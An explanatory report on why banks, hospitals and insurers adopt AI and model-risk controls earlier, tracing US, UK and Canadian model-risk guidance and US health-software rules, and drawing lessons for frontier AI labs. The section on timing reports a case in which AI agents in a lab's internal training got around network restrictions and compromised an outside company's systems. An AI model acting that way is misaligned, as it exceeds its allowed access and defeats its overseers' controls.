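# Why regulated industries adopt AI risk controls earlier, and what that predicts for frontier labs

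## What the question means and the terms it needs

Banks, hospitals and insurers work in sectors with their own regulators, and many people expect such firms to bring artificial intelligence (AI) under control sooner and more thoroughly than other firms. If they do, the reason affects what to expect from frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

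Suppose a bank and an online retailer each license the same large language model, a program that generates text in reply to text, and put it on their websites to answer customers' questions. At the bank, a manager must first enter the assistant in a central list of models, with its purpose, its limits and the name of the person responsible for it. A risk team then classifies it by its use and by how heavily the business will depend on it. People who had no part in building it review it before any customer sees it. At the retailer, the team that built the assistant decides how much to test it before launching it. The retailer still has to obey consumer and data-protection law, but no official examines how it tested the software.

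For a US bank, the "must" in this example comes from the bank's own policies. In April 2026 the federal bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on models with a version that excludes generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. A footnote in the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* leaves each bank to set controls for these tools through its own risk management. So a bank that reviews its assistant before launch goes beyond the current model-risk guidance, and any explanation of early adoption has to account for that.

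### Models and how firms check them

The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) defined a *model* as a quantitative method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to turn input data into quantitative estimates. The standard example is a credit score, which estimates the chance of default from income and repayment history. The 2026 definition adds the word "complex" and excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic and fixed-rule software with no statistical or economic theory behind it. AI developers use "model" more loosely, for any trained system, including one that writes a paragraph of advice. Comparing a bank with a frontier lab requires this looser sense, because the lab's main product would otherwise fall outside the definition.

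*Model risk* is the chance of loss or harm from a model that is wrong or that people use wrongly. An assistant built to quote bank fees is wrong if it misquotes the overdraft fee, and it is misused if branch staff consult it about mortgages, even if it quotes every fee correctly. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2024), which reproduces the 2011 guidance as the agency adopted it, treated misuse as a separate risk because even a sound model can be dangerous outside the setting its designers intended. The harms that regulators listed in 2011 were harms to the bank (financial loss, poor decisions, a damaged reputation), and the 2026 definition is narrower still, covering only adverse financial consequences. Harm to the public, which dominates discussion of frontier labs, is largely absent from both.

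*Model risk management* is an organisation's set of procedures for listing, testing, approving and monitoring its models. Its central activity is *validation*, the testing of a model before and during its use by people who did not build it. Under the 2011 guidance, validators were to have no stake in whether the model passed. Developers could do some of the testing, but an independent party had to review that work critically and add more tests. Under the 2026 text, validation "generally" comes before first use. A bank with an urgent business need can use a model sooner, in which case it might limit what the model does or monitor it more closely until the review is finished.

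Independent validation can still achieve nothing, so the regulators paired it with *effective challenge*, which is critical review by people with the skill, independence and standing to get a model changed or stopped. Standing is the easiest of these to overlook, but without it a skilled, independent reviewer can report a serious fault and change nothing. The FDIC text proposed, as a practical sign of influence, a pattern of actual cases in which validation led the bank to change a model or how it was used. It also explained that user complaints are a poor substitute because users rarely object to errors that work in their favour.

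A *general-purpose model*, such as a large language model, can do many tasks its developer did not specify, whereas a credit score does one job. The same model may answer questions from a bank's customers and write software for a retailer. *Frontier lab* is a looser term, and the companies it covers change as capabilities advance.

### Laws, rules, guidance and supervision

Laws, binding rules and guidance differ in legal force, though people outside banking tend to call them all "regulation". A *law* is an act of a legislature. A *binding rule*, which US agencies call a regulation, fills in the detail of a law, and firms are legally obliged to follow it. *Guidance* is an agency's published view of good practice. The Federal Reserve's *Role of Supervisory Guidance* (2021), itself a binding rule, confirms that guidance creates no legal obligations and that examiners will not criticise a bank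 for failing to comply with it.

*Supervision* is continuing inspection of a firm by officials, called examiners, who can see its internal records. The Federal Reserve's *About Bank Supervision* says that rules cannot anticipate every risk a bank might run, so someone has to judge how well each bank manages its risks. Randal Quarles, then the Federal Reserve's head of supervision, said in a speech discussed in the Regulatory Transparency Project's *Quarles' Conundrum of Bank Supervision* that rules serve general aims, while supervision is meant to produce "specific effects for specific institutions". Agencies also write rules through a public procedure, whereas examiners deal with one bank at a time. When examiners find that a bank manages its risks badly, they require corrective action, according to the Cleveland Fed's *Federal Reserve 101* (2025).

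A bank is formally free to ignore guidance, but doing so would be unwise because an examiner can still criticize the weakness that the guidance describes. For example, an examiner may write that nobody independent has ever tested the model behind the bank's lending decisions and that this threatens its soundness, even though the examiner may not write that the bank breached the guidance by skipping a validation. In 2018 petitioners asked the agencies to limit formal criticisms, known as "matters requiring attention", to breaches of law and demonstrably unsafe practices. The agencies declined, answering in the 2021 rule's account of the dispute that examiners try to catch deficient practices before these turn into violations. Two public-interest groups had the opposite worry, and one of them argued that banks would take the rule as a signal that they could disregard guidance more freely.

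The 2011 guidance suggests how far this blurring can go. It led to substantial compliance spending, as Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) recounts, and comments from both the industry and a regulator indicated that it was being applied more prescriptively than intended, especially at small community banks. Banks have an interest in complaining about compliance costs, so their testimony alone would be weak evidence. But in 2025 that regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), told community banks that its guidance did not require them to validate models every year, a clarification that the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) repeats. An agency has little reason to issue such a notice unless bankers or examiners have been treating a recommendation as a requirement.

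The 2026 guidance restates the formal position that non-compliance will not lead to supervisory criticism. But under its first footnote, the agencies may still act against unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor management of model risk.

In this report, a *regulated adopter* is a firm that uses AI in a sector with its own supervisor, such as a bank, and an *unregulated adopter* is one that uses AI under general law only, such as a retailer. The definition depends on supervision rather than the number of rules about AI, because banks and hospitals do not stand out on that measure. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) examined 684 federal documents on AI and found that finance and healthcare received less attention than public administration or national security. Its collection includes proposals that never took effect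 and mostly omits general laws that apply to AI without mentioning it, so it measures official attention more than legal burden.

### The three lines of defence

Large firms usually divide risk control among three groups, which risk managers call the three lines of defence. The first line is the business unit, which in the bank example is the customer-service division that runs the assistant and is accountable for what it does. The second is the risk function, which commonly includes the validators and whose specialists advise, monitor and challenge the business unit. The third is internal audit, which checks whether the other two are doing their jobs and reports to the board of directors.

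The IIA, the professional body for internal auditors, published the best-known version of the three lines model. It acknowledges that the risk function is part of management and never fully independent of it, whoever the function's head reports to. Only internal audit is independent of management, and it stays independent by making no management decisions and not vouching for work it was recently responsible for. The IIA published a revised version in July 2026. Mims (2026) finds the core structure unchanged in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model*.

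Auditors check whether the list of models is complete, whether validations happened on time, and whether the validators had any reason to overlook problems. They do not repeat the validators' tests. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) describes a chief risk officer who reports to the board on the level of risk and a head of audit who tells the board how far to trust that report.

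It is unclear whether the arrangement reduces risk, despite its popularity. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) traces the arrangement's rise to the years after the 2007–2008 financial crisis, when bank supervisors began to recommend it, and finds no high-quality study of whether it works. Randomised trials on whole companies are not feasible, and firms implement the scheme so differently that comparisons mean little. Critics argue that risk staff drift towards the outlook of the profit-making staff they work beside, or lack the expertise to contradict them, and that dividing responsibility among several groups leaves nobody really in charge. A bank's three lines show that particular people had the job of objecting, but are much weaker evidence that anyone did it well.

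### Three meanings of "earlier"

The claim that regulated firms adopt controls earlier can mean three things, and a firm may be early in one sense and late in another.

*Earlier in calendar time* means adopting controls at an earlier date. The OCC issued examination guidance on credit-scoring models in 1997 and guidance on validation in 2000. A bank whose procedures date from those years adopted controls earlier than any firm that wrote its first model policy after chatbots arrived.

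A firm adopts a control *earlier relative to deployment* when the control is in place before the first customer uses the system. Suppose a bank launched an assistant in 2023 and reviewed it in 2024, while a retailer reviewed its assistant and then launched it in 2025. The bank acted first by calendar date, but the retailer was earlier relative to deployment. A cautious firm can also look diligent by this measure, because waiting two years to launch anything gives it two extra years to prepare.

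*More complete at the same date* means that one firm has more controls in place than another on a given day. For example, the bank has a full list of its models, has tested most of them and monitors them in use, while the retailer has done one of these things or none. A survey of what firms have in place today measures completeness, but it can't show whether the controls or the systems came first unless it also records when each arrived.

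For frontier labs, the order of events matters most. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) points out that control over an irreversible decision is meaningful only if a person can exercise it before the point of no return. It adds that a model's release may be the last of hundreds of decisions, which makes "before deployment" an imprecise phrase at a lab. The paper recounts that between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and evaluations got around network restrictions and compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems. A check timed to public release would have come too late to prevent this.

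### Four kinds of control

"Controls" also covers four different things. A *policy* is a written statement of what the firm allows, such as a rule that the bank's assistant may explain fees but may not move money. A *process* is a series of steps that people carry out, such as the review before launch. A *technical control* is a restriction or check built into the system. For example, the assistant might have no connection to the payments system. The fourth kind is *evidence that the others work*, such as the record of a test in which staff tried and failed to get the assistant to make a transfer.

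The 2011 guidance already distinguished policies from the procedures that implement them and from the means of checking that staff follow both. Rosenbacke and colleagues add a distinction that matters more for AI, between technical and institutional control. Technical control is whether anyone can monitor, constrain or stop a system. Institutional control is whether identifiable people have the information, authority, independence and time to decide to do so. Neither is of much use without the other, since stopping a system takes both an off switch and someone with the authority to press it. Rosenbacke and colleagues also regard a power to stop a system as only a claim until someone has used or tested it.

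*AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems that trade securities, ranks evidence about what a system did much as an auditor would. The weakest is the system's own explanation, followed by the firm's internal logs, then re-running the decision or testing it under stress, then inspecting the model's inner workings. The strongest is outside confirmation, such as a broker's records. In the survey's invented example, a trading agent operates as if it holds 3,000 shares while the broker's statement shows 2,800, a discrepancy that questioning the agent would not have revealed.

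Policies are the easiest of the four kinds of control to produce and to count. A firm that reports in a questionnaire that it has an AI policy may have all four kinds or only a written policy.

### From using AI to building it

Banks, hospitals and insurers mostly use general-purpose models, while frontier labs build them. Even if supervised users adopt controls early, concluding that supervised builders would too requires a separate argument.

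The comparison has some merit. Banks have long built many of their own credit and trading models, and the 2011 guidance applied the same principles to these as to models bought from vendors, so the practice of independent validation developed partly among firms that build models. Bank supervision also covers firms that perform certain activities for banks under contract, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bank Supervision by Federal Regulators*.

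However, banks and frontier labs differ greatly. A bank can validate a model against a stated purpose, while a lab's customers will find their own uses for the model it sells. The bank also bears much of the loss when its credit model fails, but the worst failures of a frontier model could harm people who never dealt with the lab. Schuett says that lessons from other industries may not carry over to AI companies because of their focus on research and the breadth of the risks they create. The two kinds of firm are also connected, because banks use models that vendors host and update. Ren and colleagues warn that the version a bank validated may therefore not be the one answering its customers. A bank's examiner can order changes, while according to Rosenbacke and colleagues, outsiders at most labs can ask, warn or publish but cannot stop anything.

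How much these differences matter depends on why regulated firms adopt controls. There are three main explanations, and more than one may be partly true. The first is that examiners cause early adoption, because a firm prepares for questions from officials who can see its records and demand changes. The second is that regulated firms would build controls even if no examiner came, because they have lost money through bad models, serve customers who expect assurance and have worked with models for decades. The third is that regulated firms are ahead mainly in the policies and records that an inspector can read, and much less in controls that limit what an AI system can do.

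## How banks check the models they use

Banks began checking their models well before modern AI, and any explanation of early adoption has to account for that. US regulators wrote the main documents on these checks between 1997 and 2011, with models that scored borrowers and valued securities in mind, and drew on problems examiners had seen.

### From credit scores to every kind of model

Banks that use credit scores normally lend to applicants who score above a cut-off. Lenders had used such scores for about fifty years when OCC examiners noticed some banks misusing them. According to the OCC's *Credit Scoring Models* (1997), some banks had not trained staff to monitor a model's performance, or kept records too poor to track it. Others applied a model to products or regions it was not built for, or let loan officers override the score too often. Examiners also found models that used variables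 that might be unlawfully discriminatory.

A bank could lose money even with a sound model. The OCC described a pattern in which a bank offers credit to everyone within a range of scores and forecasts its losses from the response it expects. Many of the weaker borrowers in the range accept, while most of the stronger ones ignore the offer. Borrowers at each score repay about as the model predicted, but total losses far exceed the forecast because the bank has a larger share of weaker borrowers than it expected.

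By 2000 banks were also using models to value securities and to measure their exposure to interest rates. The OCC's *Risk Modeling* (2000) reported several cases in which managers had relied on wrong estimates or read too much into a model's results, seriously harming their bank's profits and reputation. In many more cases, banks had avoided large losses only by luck. The OCC wanted banks to validate their models by having the logic independently reviewed, comparing the models with others, and checking their predictions against later events. It also wanted controls on changes to models already in use, because a small adjustment to an assumption about interest-rate volatility could hide a trading loss from senior managers.

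The 2000 bulletin dealt mainly with validation, but a bank can validate a model properly and still use it for the wrong purpose. Meanwhile, banks were applying models to more complex products and to firm-wide risks, partly because new international capital rules encouraged it. The 2011 guidance therefore kept validation central and added standards for development, use and governance, as the OCC's *Sound Practices for Model Risk Management* (2011) explains. The regulators cited the experience of supervisors and the industry over the previous decade, and did not present the guidance as a response to the financial crisis of 2007–2008.

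The regulators also acknowledged in the conclusion of the 2011 guidance that many of the activities it described were already common in the industry. So they were partly spreading what some banks already did. The document alone doesn't show whether those practices came from examiners or from the banks' own experience.

The FDIC, which supervises many smaller state-chartered banks, formally adopted the guidance in June 2017. Its *Adoption of Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2017) gives two reasons: banks under its supervision were relying more on models, and the agencies wanted consistent expectations. The FDIC generally exempted banks with less than $1 billion in assets unless their use of models was significant, complex or unusually risky. It had already been applying the guidance to its larger banks for some time, according to *Is Your Bank Ready for New Model Risk Guidance?*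 (Levonian, Kiritz and Ravitz, 2017). Levonian had signed the OCC's 2011 bulletin.

### The 2011 procedure

Under the 2011 guidance, a bank kept an *inventory*, a list of every model in use, in development or recently retired. Each business line could keep its own list, but one party had to maintain a list for the whole firm. Each entry recorded the model's purpose, how staff actually used it, any restrictions on that use, the people responsible, and the dates of past and planned validations. The regulators suggested recording where each model's inputs came from, since one model often feeds another. If a house-price model supplies figures to a mortgage model, an error in the first will spread to the second, and a reviewer who looks only at the mortgage model may miss it.

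Large banks have too many models to test them all equally, so they commonly sort them into tiers by importance. In 2011 the regulators asked for more rigour where a model was complex, had uncertain inputs, had many uses or could do serious damage, but they didn't prescribe tiers. A bank might put the model it uses for most mortgage lending decisions in the top tier, and a model that forecasts how many people will visit a branch in the bottom tier.

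Documentation had to be detailed enough for someone unfamiliar with the model to understand how it worked, what it assumed and what its limits were. Developers who know a model well often see little value in writing this down, so the regulators advised banks to give them incentives. The OCC had pointed out in 2000 that documentation is needed because the people who built a model may leave. The strictest banks at that time required enough detail for someone else to reproduce the model exactly.

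Validators then assessed *conceptual soundness*, meaning whether the design made sense and the evidence supported it. For a credit model, they would ask why the developers chose its variables and whether the borrowers in the historical data resembled the bank's current applicants. They would also change an input slightly, such as an applicant's income, to see how far the score moved, since a large jump suggests that the model is unstable. They also tried extreme inputs to find the conditions in which the model failed.

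*Outcomes analysis* compares a model's predictions with what happened. Its best-known form is back-testing, which uses data from a period that the developers did not use to build the model. Developers often also set aside part of their original data for testing, but regulators did not accept this as a substitute because data from the same years can't show how well a model works when conditions change. Full results for a thirty-year mortgage can take thirty years, so for models with long horizons the guidance recommended early-warning measures, such as performance in the first months, in addition to the full back-test.

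*Ongoing monitoring* began on the first day of use. Staff checked that data feeds were still accurate and that only approved people could change the code. They compared the model's results with another model's and studied overrides, cases where an employee set aside the model's answer. If loan officers often overrule a score and their decisions turn out better, they probably know something that the model leaves out. The bank also had to review every model at least once a year, although the review could just confirm that earlier validation was still adequate.

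Overrides also show how a bank could formally meet a monitoring requirement without serving its purpose. In 1997 the OCC recommended calculating the override rate by dividing the number of approved applicants below the cut-off by the number of all applicants below it. If 2,000 people score too low and the bank lends to 500 of them, the rate is 25%. Some banks instead defined a band of borderline scores, for instance from 190 to 210, sent those applications to an analyst and left the decisions out of the count. The OCC objected because decisions about borderline applicants are the ones that show how well the score works.

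*Effective challenge* applied to all of these activities. To give reviewers the necessary standing, the regulators wanted validators to have explicit authority to take their findings to senior people, and control staff to have authority to restrict a model's use. They also suggested linking validators' pay to the quality of their reviews. If validation revealed significant faults, the bank was to keep the model out of use, or allow it only under tight constraints, until someone fixed them. Control staff could grant temporary exceptions to usual validation, but these needed safeguards, such as a deadline for finishing the work.

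Through *board reporting*, senior managers regularly told the board about the most significant model risks. The board or its delegates also approved the bank's policies on model risk and reviewed them each year. The reports had to cover the combined risk from the bank's models as well as the risk from each one. Ten models that share an assumption about house prices can all fail in the same month, even if each passed validation. Regulators gave no formula for adding these risks together, so boards depended heavily on their managers' judgment.

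The same principles applied to *vendor models*, which banks buy from outside suppliers. The bank was expected to obtain evidence of how the vendor had designed and tested the model, and a clear account of its limits. Vendors often keep their code secret, so validators had to rely more on changing the inputs, comparing the results with those of other models, and tracking outcomes among the bank's own customers. The bank also needed a plan in case the vendor withdrew the model or went out of business.

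In 2000, the OCC reported that banks with good validation procedures often found material errors in vendor models. Some bankers had argued that these models needed no such checking because they had already succeeded in the market, which the OCC called a misconception. The OCC's observation was general, without counts or named products, but it is some evidence that validation caught real faults.

### A worked example

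Suppose a bank's credit model predicts that 2% of 10,000 loans will default within a year, which means 200 defaults. If every loan defaults or survives independently of the others, the standard deviation, a measure of the usual variation due to chance, is:

√(10,000 × 0.02 × 0.98) = 14

At the end of the year, 260 loans have defaulted, 60 more than expected. That difference is about 4.3 standard deviations. Chance alone would produce an excess that large less than once in 10,000 tries, so the validator can't dismiss it as bad luck without questioning the assumptions behind the calculation.

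The data may be faulty, perhaps because the bank changed its definition of default during the year or counted some loans twice. If the figures are right, the next thing to check is the assumption of independence, because a recession or a factory closure can push many borrowers into default together. Even a slight correlation matters in a large portfolio. If the correlation between any two loans' defaults is 0.001, the standard deviation rises from 14 to about 46, and 260 defaults is only 1.3 standard deviations above the forecast. One bad year is then weak evidence against the model, though repeated bad years, or a bad year in a healthy economy, would be stronger.

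Suppose the validator concludes that the excess is real. What the bank should do depends on whether the model still ranks borrowers correctly. Imagine that half the loans are in a strong band with a predicted default rate of 1%, and half are in a weak band with a predicted rate of 3%. The bank expected 50 defaults in the strong band and 150 in the weak one. The 260 defaults could arise in very different ways:

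| Band | Predicted defaults | Ranking intact | Ranking damaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong (5,000 loans) | 50 | 65 | 110 |
| Weak (5,000 loans) | 150 | 195 | 150 |
| Total | 200 | 260 | 260 |

If defaults are 30% higher than predicted in both bands, weak borrowers are still three times as likely to default as strong ones, so the model ranks borrowers correctly but underestimates their risk. The OCC gave a similar example in 1997, in which a score that used to correspond to 60 good accounts for each bad one now corresponded to 30. The OCC still regarded the model as a valid predictor of relative risk if the odds had worsened in the same proportion at every score. The validator might recommend recalibrating the model by raising its predicted default rates. Under the 2011 guidance, someone independent had to review that adjustment.

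The model's ranking of borrowers is damaged if, for example, defaults in the strong band have more than doubled while the weak band has performed as predicted. Raising every prediction by the same proportion would make the forecasts for the weak band wrong without correcting those for the strong one. The validator would look for something the model leaves out, such as heavy borrowing elsewhere by people with good repayment histories, and would probably recommend rebuilding the model. The new version would need validation before use.

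The OCC estimated that a new model could take 12 to 24 months to develop and validate. The bank has to manage its losses in the meantime. It could raise the cut-off score, or tighten its lending policy by asking some groups of borrowers for more collateral. The OCC allowed banks to do nothing if they had good evidence that the change was small and temporary, but a bank that was wrong would keep adding bad loans for as long as it waited.

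Default counts arrive late, because a borrower's creditworthiness may take up to two years to become apparent. Validators therefore also watch whether the mix of applicants has changed, often with the *population stability index* (PSI). For each score band, they take the actual share of applicants and the share they expected, and calculate:

PSI = sum of (actual share − expected share) × ln(actual share ÷ expected share)

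Here ln is the natural logarithm. If the bank expected a 50/50 split between the two bands and found 60/40, the calculation is:

(0.60 − 0.50) × ln(0.60 ÷ 0.50) + (0.40 − 0.50) × ln(0.40 ÷ 0.50) ≈ 0.018 + 0.022 ≈ 0.04

An index of zero means no change. As a rule of thumb, many lenders treat a value below 0.1 as a minor shift and one above 0.25 as a major shift. The OCC's 1997 bulletin listed population stability analysis among its early-warning reports but did not set a cut-off, nor did the 2011 guidance. With a result of 0.04, a validator would normally record the figure and continue routine monitoring.

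The validator should still check which band grew, because the index is the same in either direction. If 60% of the bank's 10,000 borrowers are now in the strong band, the bank should expect fewer defaults. If 60% are in the weak band, the model's own rates imply 220 defaults rather than 200, so the change in mix would explain 20 of the 60 extra defaults. The index also ignores the number of applicants. A 60/40 split gives 0.04 whether there are 100 applicants or 10,000, although it could plausibly be chance only in the smaller group. A low value therefore means that any shift is modest, but it doesn't rule one out.

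### Whether the guidance was a rule

In 2019 Senator Thom Tillis asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, whether the Federal Reserve's 2011 letter was a "rule" under the Congressional Review Act of 1996. GAO's *Board of Governors of the Federal Reserve System* (2019) concluded that it was. The finding applied only to that Act and did not make the letter's guidance binding on banks.

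The Congressional Review Act requires an agency to send each new rule to Congress before it takes effect, which gives Congress a chance to overturn it. With some exceptions, the Act defines a rule as any agency statement of future effect that implements, interprets or prescribes law or policy. The Federal Reserve told GAO that its supervisory letters were not binding. GAO replied that Congress had intended the Act to cover non-binding guidance too. GAO also found that the exception for internal agency procedures did not apply, because the guidance could lead banks to change their operations and so had a substantial effect on them.

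The Federal Reserve had never submitted the 2011 guidance to Congress. *Congressional Review Act* (Brannon and Carey, 2024) explains that a GAO opinion of this kcan allow Congress to begin overturning a document that an agency did not submit. Congress first did this successfully in 2018, against a different agency action, but the model-risk guidance remained in place until regulators replaced it. GAO's opinion is only modest evidence that the guidance carried practical weight, because its lawyers reasoned from the wording, including the instruction that "all banks should ensure" consistency with the guidance, and did not study how banks had responded.

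### The 2026 guidance

The three bank regulators replaced the 2011 guidance on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) limits the term "model" to complex methods that produce numerical estimates and are based on statistics, economics or finance. A credit score based on machine learning still counts as a model. The guidance excludes generative AI and also agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks with some independence. The regulators say they excluded both because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The OCC announced the same day that the agencies planned to issue a request for information on banks' use of AI, including these two kinds.

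The regulators expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, up from the FDIC's 2017 threshold of $1 billion. A smaller bank may still be covered if it relies heavily on complex models or does business outside traditional community banking.

The new guidance says that non-compliance will not lead to supervisory criticism. The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) says that non-compliance "alone" will not do so. This qualification is consistent with the footnote that preserves the agencies' power to act against unsafe practices and violations of law.

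Much of the 2011 procedure remains, including validation, effective challenge and the monitoring of results. The text now explains more fully how to judge a model's importance, or *materiality*, which depends on how much business the model affects and what the bank uses it for. If a bank considers a model immaterial, it may do little more than list it, monitor its performance and watch for changes that would make it material.

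The changes in wording mostly give banks more freedom. The new text drops the annual review and the passage on regular reports to the board. The inventory, which banks "should maintain" under the 2011 text, now appears as "common industry practice". The regulators also write that the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review rather than on how the bank organises its risk staff. The 2011 text already let banks judge independence by results, but it put more weight on separating validators from developers. The law firm Davis Polk's commentary, *Visual memo key changes under federal banking agencies revised model risk*, describes the new approach as more principles-based.

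The OCC withdrew several related documents on the same day, including its examiners' handbook on model risk and the 1997 bulletin on credit scoring. That bulletin's appendix explained how examiners would look for discrimination in credit scores, for example by comparing which applicants benefited from overrides. The laws against lending discrimination remain in force.

How banks respond to these changes could help show why they check their models. If they drop annual reviews and board reports now that the text no longer includes them, they probably kept up those practices to satisfy examiners. If most banks keep them, habit or self-interest becomes a better explanation, though banks may also keep them in case a later administration restores the old expectations.

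### The United Kingdom and Canada

British and Canadian regulators have moved towards defining models more broadly and stating more explicitly what they expect of banks. The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, published *Model risk management principles for banks* (SS1/23) on 17 May 2023, and it took effect a year later. Its five principles cover model identification and classification, governance, development and use, independent validation, and measures to limit the damage when a model underperforms.

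SS1/23 spells out some practices that the US regulators left to each bank. Firms are to sort their models into tiers by risk and give a named senior manager responsibility for the whole framework. They must also assess themselves against the principles at least once a year and report the findings to their boards. The PRA's definition of a model allows qualitative output, whereas both US definitions require quantitative estimates. The PRA's definition could therefore cover a language model that summarises loan applications for a credit officer, although SS1/23 does not discuss that case.

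SS1/23 applies only to UK-incorporated banks, building societies and certain investment firms that have permission to use their own models to calculate regulatory capital, the financial cushion they must hold against losses. The PRA had consulted on broader coverage and explained the change in *PS6/23*, the policy statement that accompanied the final text. Insurers, credit unions and UK branches of foreign banks are outside its scope, though the PRA invites firms that lack this permission to consider the principles.

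The new version of Canada's Guideline E-23, from the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), takes effect on 1 May 2027 and applies to insurers and foreign bank branches as well as to banks and trust and loan companies. The current version, from 2017, applies only to deposit-taking institutions, as Mondaq's *OSFI quarterly release updates for capital adequacy model risk management* notes. OSFI's 2023 draft also covered federally regulated private pension plans, but the final text does not, according to Torys' *OSFI updates and expands scope of Guideline E-23* (2025).

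The new Canadian definition explicitly includes AI and machine learning. Firms complained during the consultation that it was too broad, and OSFI replied that it had kept the definition "intentionally broad". OSFI was more flexible on timing. The draft allowed twelve months for implementation and some firms asked for three years, so OSFI set the 2027 date. It also observed that many institutions had already begun the work. Some Canadian firms are therefore changing their procedures before the guideline takes effect, but after their supervisor told them what it would expect.

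## How hospitals and insurers check the models they use

The US guidance on model risk covers a bank's models wherever the bank uses them. The rules for a hospital's models depend on what each model does and who supplies it, and several federal offices share oversight. Insurers answer to state regulators, who have only recently begun to examine insurers' AI systematically.

### Which tools the FDA reviews

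The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 took some software out of this category, including programs for billing and scheduling and some that advise clinicians. Advisory software is exempt only if it meets four conditions. It can't analyse medical images or signals such as a heart tracing. It must work from medical information of the kind found in patient records and clinical guidelines, and it must advise a health professional rather than a patient. The professional must be able to review the basis for the advice independently, without relying mainly on the software.

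A program that looks for strokes in brain scans is therefore a device, but one that suggests drugs from a published guideline, and shows the guideline, usually isn't. Risk scores are harder to classify. In 2024 the FDA authorised a tool that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, but hospitals had already used other sepsis alerts for years without authorisation. In January 2026 the agency relaxed its approach to advisory software, partly by tolerating some programs that offer a single recommendation instead of a list of options.

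The manufacturer tests a device, and FDA staff review the evidence before the device goes on sale. For most AI devices, the manufacturer passes this review by showing that the device is about as safe and effective as a similar product already on the market. The FDA can also approve a plan for future changes to a model, so the manufacturer doesn't have to seek a new review for each planned update. The FDA doesn't check whether the product works equally well in every hospital that buys it.

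The FDA was still deciding how to treat generative AI in August 2026, when it published a discussion paper on the technology's "unique risks" and asked for comments (Reuter, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on generative AI regulations*). The bank regulators had announced a similar consultation four months earlier.

### The federal model card and its repeal

Hospitals get many prediction tools as part of their health-record software. Developers can have this software certified by the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). According to HHS (2023), more than 96% of hospitals used certified products. That gave ONC a way to influence tools that the FDA doesn't review.

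Since January 2025, developers of certified health software have had to give users 31 facts about each predictive tool they supply with it. This "model card" covers who built and paid for the tool, which patients it is meant for, what data it was trained on and how well it performs. Developers also have to manage the tool's risks. Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) explains that the duty applies when the tool comes "as part of certified health IT". A hospital that buys a tool separately may therefore not get the same information, and hospitals that do get the card have no duty to read it.

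In October 2026 ONC issued a rule, HTI-5, that removes both the model card and the risk-management duty. The office argued that clinicians rarely opened the cards and that the cost of compliance discouraged investment. It also considered algorithm safety a matter for the FDA and the federal non-discrimination rule. Most public comments opposed the change, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). Some pointed out that the main readers were the hospital staff who choose and oversee software, which makes low readership among clinicians a weak argument for repeal.

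ONC scaled back other parts of its proposal. It had planned to remove 34 of the program's 60 certification criteria, according to ASTP/ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, but the final rule removes only 14. The final rule keeps the repeal of the model card in full, as Pennic (2026) describes in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*. It takes effect on 28 December 2026, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, so the old duties still formally apply in early December.

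### The non-discrimination rule and voluntary guidance

The non-discrimination rule comes from section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act and applies to healthcare providers that receive federal money, including almost every hospital. Since May 2025, these providers have had to make reasonable efforts to identify which of their patient-care tools use race, sex, age, disability or similar characteristics as inputs, and then to reduce the risk that those tools discriminate. Crowell's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care* notes that the rule covers paper flowcharts for sorting emergency patients as well as software. The rule doesn't cover tools for billing or scheduling.

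This rule is still in force. A federal court struck down the wider regulation's gender identity provisions in October 2025, and a notice in the Federal Register (2026) confirms that the other provisions stand. Whether anyone will enforce them is less clear. The American College of Radiology observed in 2025 that the department had reorganised and had taken down several online compliance guides.

In 2026 the department also stopped using disparate impact, meaning unequal effects without proof of intent, to establish discrimination under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act. KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) examines the change. Section 1557 is a separate law that builds on Title VI, and a biased prediction tool usually harms people without anyone intending it. ONC was therefore relying on the non-discrimination rule to replace the model card while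 the department was retreating from the kind of claim that would matter most for biased tools.

Hospitals can also use private guidance. In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, published joint recommendations on using AI responsibly. They advise hospitals to set up a governance structure, check tools for risk and bias, monitor them in use, train staff and report safety problems confidentially. The guidance is voluntary, so the federal repeal doesn't affect it and hospitals can ignore it without losing accreditation.

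### One tool from purchase to monitoring

Suppose a hospital wants a tool that predicts which patients will be readmitted within 30 days of going home, so that nurses can call those at highest risk. The hospital's AI committee, if it has one, first asks the vendor what data the tool was trained on and how well it performed elsewhere. Until 28 December, the vendor must supply much of this information if the tool is part of certified software. After that, the hospital will have to write the request into its contract. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to demand the same 31 facts at purchase and with every update.

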